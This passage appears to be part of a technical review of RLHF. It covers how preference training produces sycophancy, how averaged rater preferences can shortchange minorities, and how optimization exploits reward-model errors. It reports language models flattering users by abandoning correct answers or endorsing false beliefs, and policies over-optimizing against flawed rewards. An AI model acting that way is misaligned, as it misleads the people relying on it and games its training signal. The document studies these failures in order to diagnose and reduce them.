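Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the deeper problem is timing, because users rate an answer right away but bad advice about a relationship or a career may take months to do harm. They propose that developers offer an optional mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision. This would address the cause more directly than better labels would, but nobody has yet shown that such training works, and later outcomes are scarce, noisy and hard to trace to any one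 response.

### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

All this suggests that models become sycophantic during preference training. In 2026, two studies measured open models after each training stage and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, by Blank, Ying and colleagues, attributes sycophancy to preference training, or at least to one common method. They asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected to the answer in 11 ways without suggesting another. OLMo 3 7B abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

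The DPO data did not seem to train the model to do this. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and just 11 examples in the whole dataset involved a user correcting a fact. When exactly one of two responses endorsed a user's false belief, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Judging by that figure, training on these comparisons should have made the model less likely to endorse false beliefs.

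Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. In half of the data, the preferred response always came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Under the same objections, the large model gave in 13.6% of the time and the small one 0.6%. DPO looks for the reward that best explains the labels, and here the best explanation of a response winning is that the large model was more likely to write it:

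implied reward = log( probability under the preferred teacher / probability under the rejected teacher )

Training therefore pushes the student toward whatever distinguishes the large model from the small one, possibly including habits that don't appear in the data. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's responses always won, the student gave in only 0.6% of the time. But its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many of its responses contained no readable answer.

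They also trained 15 students with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Six other training methods that compare good and bad responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Imitating only the preferred responses had less than half the effect.

Teachers' sycophancy may not be the whole explanation, because the preferred teacher was usually also the larger one. In two pairs the smaller model was the more sycophantic, and the results conflicted. OLMo 2 7B gives in more than OLMo 2 32B, and preferring the smaller model's responses produced the more sycophantic student, at 17.9% against 11.9%. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less than Qwen3-4B, but preferring the larger model's responses still raised the student's rate to 24.5%, while the reverse lowered it to 6.6%, so something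 else that comes with size seems to matter too.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B on three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning correct answers, agreeing with users' opinions, and protecting users' feelings when giving personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the model's sycophancy score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points.

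The two studies share two models, and their results are less contradictory than their titles:

| Percentage of sycophantic responses | OLMo 3: SFT | OLMo 3: DPO | Tülu 3: SFT | Tülu 3: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without another answer (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Objection naming a wrong answer (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| Rebuttals on mathematics and medicine (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
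| Agreement with opinions (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's feelings (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Both found that DPO made OLMo 3 more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 less likely. They differ mainly in how large the change looks. On OLMo 3, the SFT score is 40% of the DPO score if the objection names no other answer, and 101% if it names a wrong one. Comparing the same two models on the same questions could therefore suggest either that DPO made a large difference or that it made almost none. When a test is so strong that the SFT model gives in nearly every time, it can't show DPO making things much worse.

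The comparison also depends on what counts as zero. In the opinion test the model chooses between two options, so a model that ignored the user would agree about half the time. Tülu 3's SFT score is 92% of its DPO score, but if we count only agreement above 50%, the share drops to 83%. Even a high share doesn't mean that SFT caused the sycophancy, because the base models already agreed with users' opinions about 72% of the time.

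### Two kinds of giving in

Part of the dispute comes from treating different behaviors as one, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 versions of models from five families. When a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, it swayed every base model, and a professor's claim swayed them more than an unreliable person's. But base models largely kept their answers when the user objected afterward without giving a reason or another answer. Every version with further training, including those with only SFT, gave in to these objections more often than its base model.

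Deferring to a claim in the prompt seems to come from pretraining, and backing down in conversation from later training. This makes sense because ordinary text contains many examples of people trusting experts, while assistants learn to apologize when challenged largely through assistant training. It doesn't explain why the base models in the study by Yang and colleagues abandoned 59–78% of their correct answers when rebutted, more than the same models did after SFT. But the rebuttals escalated to arguments with citations, so they tested deference to claims as well as backing down.

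Even for one behavior, the rate at which answers change can mislead. Yao and colleagues separate two quantities:

- The gap is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the answer the user suggests, before the user suggests it.
- The push is how much the suggestion shrinks the gap.

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and the user's claim has a push of 1.5. The model switches. After training, the gap is 4 and the push is 3, so the model keeps its answer, although the user's claim influences it twice as much as before. Training that makes a model more confident and tests that use easy questions can both hide growing deference.

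In conversation, a model's confidence does less to keep it from changing its answer. When the user objected and named another answer, most of the trained models gave up confident answers about as often as uncertain ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance, since a model that treated the objection as evidence would change its uncertain answers more often.

### Whose preferences?

We can learn little about human raters from the open models in these studies. A GPT judge chose the preferred responses for Tülu 3, while OLMo 3 used some pairs labeled by a GPT judge and others in which the larger model's response was automatically preferred. Both are called "preference training", although this difference between them mattered most. When Blank and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, DPO raised the rate of giving in from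 11% to 27%, whereas the original DPO data had lowered it to 7%. The method and the prompts were the same, so the difference must have come from the responses and how they were labeled.

An AI judge's instructions can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring guides for 20 appealing values, such as empathy and supportiveness. In the guide for social harmony, Claude instructed the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one small Llama model on scores from a guide that favored the value and another on scores from a guide that favored its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group of models and 36.9% in the second. The effect was small, and they had deliberately picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked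 at random, the differences went in both directions.

SFT data can reflect rater preferences too, because much of it consists of responses written by other companies' assistants, which had already been through preference training. If human raters made those assistants sycophantic, a new model could pick up the habit by imitating them, and a comparison of its training stages would make SFT look like the source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. They used the models' internal activity to estimate how sycophantic each dataset was, and found that SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples in training. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that SFT contributes more.

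This is weak evidence because preference training learns from the difference between two responses, and a dataset's average reveals little about that difference. In all three model families, the preferred responses scored as more sycophantic than the rejected ones. A small dataset with a consistent difference could easily have more effect than a large one without it. The experiment with OLMo 3 supports this, since training on pairs changed the model more than twice as much as imitating the preferred responses alone.

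To settle whether human raters cause sycophancy, researchers would have to train the same SFT model on human and AI labels for the same pairs of responses, and test it before and after training with both mild and strong objections. Neither study did this. For now, the evidence from human feedback consists of the bias in public votes, the mixed results for Claude 2 and OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

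### Removing the reward for agreement

The right remedy depends on the source of the sycophancy. If the source is biased comparisons, developers can collect more examples in which the user is wrong or give such examples more weight. This wouldn't have helped OLMo 3, which remained just as sycophantic after Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples. They recommend choosing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. This takes little extra work, but developers must first measure how sycophantic those models are.

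The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues propose changes the reward instead. Without it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio m₁/m₀ from the odds formula, with m₁ for agreeing responses and m₀ for corrections. A penalty of λ multiplies those odds by exp(−βλ), so the smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time. Half of its agreeing responses earn a reward of 0 and half earn 2, while all corrections earn 1. The average rewards are equal, but agreement rises to 40% at β = 1 because the agreeing responses that earn 2 gain the most probability. Subtracting a penalty of 0.43 from the reward for every agreeing response brings agreement back to 30%. At β = 2, agreement would rise to 62% without a penalty, and keeping it at 30% takes a penalty of 0.66. A developer who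 changes the optimization pressure therefore needs to recalculate the penalty.

This penalty changes the trained model less, as measured by KL divergence, than any other way to stop agreement from rising. It preserves the relative probabilities among agreeing responses and among corrections. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested it on a real model, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. The penalty also needs a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's.

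Editing the reward model has had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* removed the internal signal that separates agreement from disagreement in several reward models. This cut the rate at which one model switched to the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16.0% on one test, but raised a different model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7% on another.

Even a perfect penalty only keeps sycophancy at the base policy's level. For OLMo 3, it could have kept the rate of giving in to a plain objection at 12% instead of 32%. But when the objection named a wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the penalty would not have lowered that rate.

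## Averaging people who want different things

Raters often disagree, as the InstructGPT labelers did on about a quarter of their comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from people wanting different things, but a standard reward model treats it all as noise around one shared opinion. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

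### A mild majority against a few people with a lot at stake

Their example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. A minority needs that information to see how they could afford college. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that perhaps 80% of users are high-income. They give no utilities (what each answer is worth to a person, here from 0 to 1), so the ones in this table are invented:

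| Users | Share | Answer with the grant | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low-income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.60 | 0.48 |

If everybody picks the answer they prefer, the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and Bradley–Terry gives it log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 more reward. Suppose the base policy gives each answer half the time, for an average utility of 0.54. Training at β = 1 cuts the grant answer's share to 20% and average utility to 0.504. At β = 2, the grant answer's share falls to 6% and average utility to 0.487. High-income users' utility rises from 0.55 to 0.58 at β = 1, while low-income users' utility drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Both trained models are worse on average than the base policy, although every rater labeled honestly and made no mistakes.

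More labels wouldn't help, because the comparisons would come out the same if the high-income users had a lot to lose and the low-income users only a little to gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

Oddly, careless raters are better here. Suppose each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula individually, with a sharpness s:

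P(A preferred to B) = σ(s × (utility of A − utility of B))

People with little at stake then choose almost at random, while people with a lot at stake rarely make mistakes, so how often each person makes mistakes indicates how much they care.

| Sharpness s | High-income users who pick the grant answer | Low-income users who pick it | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 73% | 52.6% |
| 4.6 | 39% | 99% | 50.8% |
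| 10 | 27% | 100% | 41.5% |
| No errors | 0% | 100% | 20% |

Below a sharpness of about 5, the grant answer wins and training improves the average. Above that, training makes it worse.

### The learned ranking is a Borda count

With two responses, the one most raters prefer gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, the reward ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response drawn at random from those being compared. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score.

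Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, changing one response's reward can't improve the fit any further, which requires

Borda score of y = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is how often y wins, and the right side is how often the reward model predicts it will. The right side increases with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Ernst Zermelo found this identity in 1929 while working on tournament results.

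The Borda order often matches the order of average utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two match when people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent across responses (plus a mild technical condition). The orders can differ when one response matters far more to some people than the alternatives do, as with the grant.

Borda scores also depend on which other responses are in the comparison set. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and then C is added, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it now earns more reward than A. Raters who prefer A could reverse this by pretending to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have this kind of incentive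 to lie. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies, though somebody has to decide what counts as a near-copy.

A less flexible reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater prefers the same one. Halpern and colleagues review a proof of this for reward models built as a weighted sum of fixed features.

### How far below the best possible?

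Average utility is a common measure for a population with varied preferences. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) justifies it with a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which uses a few axioms about rational choice and equal treatment to show that utilities should be added up. Using average utility is open to dispute because a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh many others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much of it a training method can lose:

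distortion = highest average utility within reach / average utility of the trained policy

With error-free raters and strong pressure, the grant example has a distortion of 0.60/0.48 = 1.25. Gölz and colleagues look for the worst case over all populations whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the formula with sharpness s. (They write β for this sharpness, which has nothing to do with optimization pressure.) Their bounds use the quantity

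D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

If a person picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is 4.6 and D is 2.34. With unlimited data and no KL penalty:

- No method that gets one comparison from each rater can guarantee a distortion below D when there are many possible responses.
- RLHF guarantees at most D², or 5.5. Its worst case is at least 3.1 at this sharpness, and grows at least in proportion to s when s is large.

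Populations like the following set the limit on all methods. About 2.3% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and everything else at 0.01. At s = 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, even though A's average utility is 2.34 times that of any other response. A learner can therefore only guess which response is best on average. If the base policy already spread its answers evenly, guessing leaves average utility unchanged, so training misses a possible improvement but doesn't make the model worse.

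Gölz and colleagues recommend an existing alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which has no reward model. It treats training as a game in which two policies each write a response and the one that raters prefer wins. The method looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any policy allowed by the KL limit. To see why this guarantees D, let ℓ = (σ(s) − ½)/s. For any two policies,

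win rate − ½ ≤ s × (¼ × own average utility − ℓ × opponent's average utility)

The game's solution wins at least half the time against every allowed opponent, including the one with the highest average utility. The right side therefore can't be negative, so the highest average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) = D times the solution's. But when there are only two responses, this method also picks the one the majority prefers, so it wouldn't have helped the low-income students.

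### Comparing responses the model never gives

RLHF can do much worse when training has to keep the model near its base policy and raters mostly compare responses that the base policy rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. A version of their construction with rounder numbers, at s = 4.6, goes like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
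| Utility to 96% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility to 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Share of responses drawn for comparison | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| Share of base policy's responses | 50% | 50% | 0% |

In a direct comparison, 69% of raters would choose A over B, but nearly all the labels on A and B come from comparisons with C, which B wins 4.9% of the time and A wins 4.4%. B therefore gets slightly more reward than A. C gets the most, but the base policy can't produce it, so strong optimization pressure turns an even mix of A and B into nearly all B. Average utility falls from 0.116 to about 0.04, well below the base policy. The pairwise game would select A instead.

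The example is fragile, though, because C's learned reward is about 3 points above the others', while B's is only 0.03 above A's. If the base policy produced C once in a million responses, average utility would fall by about 2% and then rise to 0.78 by β = 5 as the policy shifted to C.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch and is not a general property of RLHF. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which limits how extreme the rewards can be. Under what they call a representative strength of KL penalty, distortion grows roughly as s × B. Here B is an upper limit on the log of the ratio between how often a response appears in comparisons and how often the base policy produces it. For C, that log ratio is 13.8 in the one-in-a-million case and infinite in the original. If the compared responses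 come from the base policy, distortion grows only in proportion to s, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

Developers who collect comparisons of their own model's latest responses roughly meet this condition, but those who reuse a public dataset of other models' responses may not. The pairing of responses also matters, because Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They note that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

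### Worse than before, and for whom?

Because distortion compares the trained model with the best one possible, even a large value doesn't mean that training did harm. But a step in Gölz and colleagues' proof also gives a guarantee relative to the base policy. If the compared responses come from the base policy and there is no KL penalty, then

average utility after RLHF ≥ average utility before / D

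At s = 4.6, the model keeps at least 43% of the average utility it started with. With well-matched data, RLHF can still make people worse off on average, as in the grant example, but it can't make average utility collapse unless raters' choices are very sharp.

An average doesn't show which people are served badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well several ways of combining preferences would serve each of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries. The researchers fitted each person's preferences separately, using 15 features of the responses. The baseline was choosing at random between the two responses in each comparison.

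Simulated RLHF left some annotators worse off than random choice would have. The policy with the highest possible average utility also left some worse off, so RLHF's way of aggregating preferences can't be the whole reason. When people want opposite things, a single model may have to disappoint some of them. Wojtowicz and colleagues could prevent these losses by requiring a minimum utility for everyone, but this lowered the average, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate.

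The worst-case pattern, in which a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, did not arise in this dataset or in three others, on kidney allocation, food donations and trolley problems, so letting a random person decide each answer lost only a limited part of the best possible average. This matters for RLHF because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that their simulated RLHF has the same average effect on each person as this lottery when raters make no errors and each has equal influence on every question.

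The result is reassuring about typical disagreements, but it probably understates the effect of strong training. The lottery corresponds to β = 1 in the grant example, where the model mentioned the grant 20% of the time, matching the share of raters who wanted it. A larger β moves the model toward always giving the answer the majority prefers. The strength of each person's preferences is also estimated partly from how consistently they chose, so someone who cared a great deal but answered carelessly would look indifferent.

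### Telling the raters apart

Different instructions can cause the same trouble as different people. In HH-RLHF, some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless, but a reward model trained on both can't tell which is which. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot:

| Human labels used for training | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
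|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model compromises between the two goals and gets a quarter of the jailbreaks wrong. To fix this, Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed for hidden reasons. In their better version, judging responses by the low end of the range cut the error on jailbreaks to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, to 66.2%. They tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot with them.

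This approach suits harmful answers, where caution is the right response to disagreement. But if most users score the Pell Grant information slightly low and a few score it very high, the low end of the range reflects the majority, and the chatbot would still leave the information out.

Recording which comparisons came from the same person would address the cause more directly. With one comparison per rater, a population that doesn't care either way looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, under mild conditions and when utilities are a weighted sum of known features. A developer could then choose openly whether to maximize the average or protect the people with the most to lose.

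## Too much optimization for the amount of feedback

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it will make mistakes even if raters want the same things, can check every answer and choose honestly. Most of these mistakes do little harm when responses come straight from the base policy. They do more harm under optimization, which favors responses that the reward model overrates.

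### Selecting for error

Suppose the true values of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. The response best-of-16 picks then has an average learned reward of 2.5 but an average true value of only 1.25. The rest is error, because picking the highest learned reward favors responses that the reward model overestimates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

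Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normally distributed values and errors:

share of the reward gain that is real = variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

Under these assumptions, true value never falls, so extra optimization is wasteful but harmless. True value can fall only if something goes wrong specifically among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data contains only cases where longer answers are better. The model learns that length is always good, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data. At those lengths, the rule no longer holds.

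### The curves from 2022

Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true value of each response. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models.

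Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the two methods. Both curves rise, peak and fall. With best-of-N, the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and with PPO at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

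Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true value peaked higher and later. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times didn't help.

The size of the model being optimized mattered less. A 6B model gained less than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made PPO stop earlier on the same curve without raising it, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Because PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same gain, a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

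The experiment leaves out every problem with the raters themselves, because it counted whatever the gold model scored highly as good. The evidence from human labels is more limited. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their human comparisons, then optimized against one and measured with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the model moved further from its starting point. This shows the winner's curse, but not a fall in the second score. The InstructGPT labelers gave low ratings to models trained with no KL penalty, which is closer to direct evidence of a fall.

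### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it over-optimizes too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on people's comparisons of summaries. The experiments used DPO and two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven levels of optimization pressure. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

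Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under high optimization pressure, models often performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse with further training. Gao's PPO formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Correcting for length changed the curve, but win rates still fell.

The 1B model over-optimized almost immediately and the 6.9B model much less, especially with IPO. This is consistent with Gao's findings that the size of the optimized model hardly matters but a larger reward model helps. In DPO, the same network is both the optimized model and the reward model, so making it larger also makes the reward model larger.

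Developers can't easily tell from their training statistics when win rate peaks. With DPO and SLiC, win rate had little relation to either the loss or the model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected responses. With IPO, the relation was weak and existed only because larger models did better on both the training statistics and win rate.

### How much gain can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K nats, the largest attainable gain in true value grows in proportion to

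√min(log M, K)

So whichever is scarcer, data or KL divergence, sets the limit. This result comes from a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The comparison pairs are fixed before anyone sees a label, and the base policy contains no information about the true values.

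The limit from KL divergence follows from a standard inequality: the average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the log of the average of its exponential under the old one. Apply this to t × (true value − its average), for any positive t. The base policy chooses blindly among normally distributed values, so the log term is at most t²σ²/2, which gives

t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

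Dividing by t and choosing the best t, which is √(2K)/σ, gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from data is more intuitive. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels carry no information about any other response. The policy can therefore gain only by picking a good response among those that appear in the comparisons and suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. It can't do better than the best of them. The largest of n normal values is at most about σ√(2 log n) above average, and the exact version of this argument gives

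gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and picks the highest-ranked, which costs at most K nats. Its gain is about

σ√(2 min(K, log(p√(2M))))

When M is large, this falls short of the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2, because log √M is half of log M. If the labels are noisy but follow the Bradley–Terry formula, ranking responses by their share of wins works almost as well, given enough comparisons.

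True value falls because reward models' confidence doesn't match the evidence in their labels. The theorem doesn't explain this fall, because in its proof the learned reward is the correct expected value of each response given the labels. A policy that optimizes this reward can't get worse as K grows, for the same reason that free evidence can't hurt Good's ideal agent. KL divergence beyond log M doesn't help the policy, but it doesn't hurt it either.

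### The test with a 70B model as rater

In this experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model from the Nemotron family, instead of people, labeled pairs of responses that a 4B Qwen model had written to prompts from Chatbot Arena. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized against each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gain in the 70B model's score at any level of optimization.

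They fitted a straight line to these peak gains against each of four functions of M. The table shows the share of variation (R²) each line explained when they approximated the ideal solution of KL-penalized training.

| Reward model and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact labels | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B, noisy labels | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
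| 1.7B, noisy labels | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4B, exact labels | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten combinations of model, labels and method, including best-of-N, the fit for √log M ranged from 0.947 to 0.992. Growth is clearly very slow, but the evidence that it follows √log M rather than log M is weaker. A plain logarithm fits the 0.6B results about equally well, and the square root fits better by a statistically significant margin only for the larger models with exact labels.

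The experiment tests only the part of the law about the amount of data, because it uses the best level of optimization pressure for each M. It also increases M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The results therefore don't show whether 300,000 comparisons on a few prompts would do as well. Every response in the test was also new. Taken literally, the theory implies that comparisons don't help with responses that were never compared. The real reward models must therefore have gained by generalizing, which the theory leaves out, so the law is better supported as a description than as an explanation.

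### What ten times more data buys

If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, raising M from 300,000 to 3 million multiplies the gain by √(14.91/12.61) = 1.087. At a dollar per comparison, that 9% increase costs another $2.7 million. Doubling the gain achieved with 300,000 comparisons would require raising M to the fourth power, or about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

This may be too pessimistic, because the fitted lines don't have to pass through zero. √log M rises by 1.02 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and by 0.31 between 300,000 and 3 million. If 600 comparisons gave no gain, which is plausible given Gao's threshold of about 2,000, the next 2.7 million would add 30% to the gain from the first 300,000.

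More data also justifies more optimization, but not much more. Multiplying the number of comparisons, M, by ten raises log M by 2.3, which supports about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. With best-of-N, the KL divergence is roughly log N − 1, so N can grow in proportion to M.

### Random noise and systematic bias

If more labels add so little, noise in the labels should do little harm. Suppose a careless rater flips each label with probability ε. For close comparisons, matching the precision of clean labels then takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 4 times as many with 25% flipped, 25 times with 40%, and 100 times with 45%. By the proportional law, 300,000 comparisons would give only 6% less gain than clean ones with 25% flipped, and 20% less with 45% flipped.

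The measurements roughly agree. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) tested three kinds of noise on two tasks. Below a noise rate of 30%, adding 10 points of noise lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at a noise rate of 45%, with a win rate above one half, and did harm only when the labels were completely random. In Aouad and colleagues' experiment, 33.6% of the noisy labels were wrong and the peak gain still grew in much the same way, though most of those errors were on close calls, where they matter least.

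The three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same noise rate, but this can't be true of every kind. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and each prompt gets 11 labels. If the errors are random, the majority is wrong on about one prompt in 3,400. If all the errors fall on a tenth of the prompts, where every rater makes the same mistake, the majority is wrong on one prompt in ten, and extra labels never help. Wen and colleagues measured the harm from one such bias. Rewarding programs for passing only the two simplest tests raised people's acceptance of wrong programs by 18 percentage points.

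Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, try to handle errors that depend on what the rater is judging. They adapt the DPO loss to assume that

chance of the observed label = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the rater's real preference matches the label. They estimate ε separately for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is and how strongly the model favors one of them. If the estimate is above one half, training can reverse the label.

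This should work when long or difficult responses make raters careless. It is riskier when raters are biased, because the labels alone can't show the direction of the bias, as with the warm and blunt medical answers.

### Errors with heavy tails

Random errors in the learned reward can also be harmful if extreme ones are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty may then fail completely. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

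exp(t × x) × P(reward > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

When the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base policy arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the base policy, but very rarely produces a response with an enormous reward.

Suppose a policy's responses have a 10/x probability of earning a reward above x. This raises average reward by at least 10. The table gives the KL divergence this requires when the base policy's probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ (a heavy tail) and when it is exp(−x) (a light tail).

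| x | Probability of a reward above x | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain extra reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by favoring outputs with rarer and more extreme errors. In the ideal solution for KL-penalized training, the normalizing constant Z is infinite at any optimization pressure above zero, so there is no best policy.

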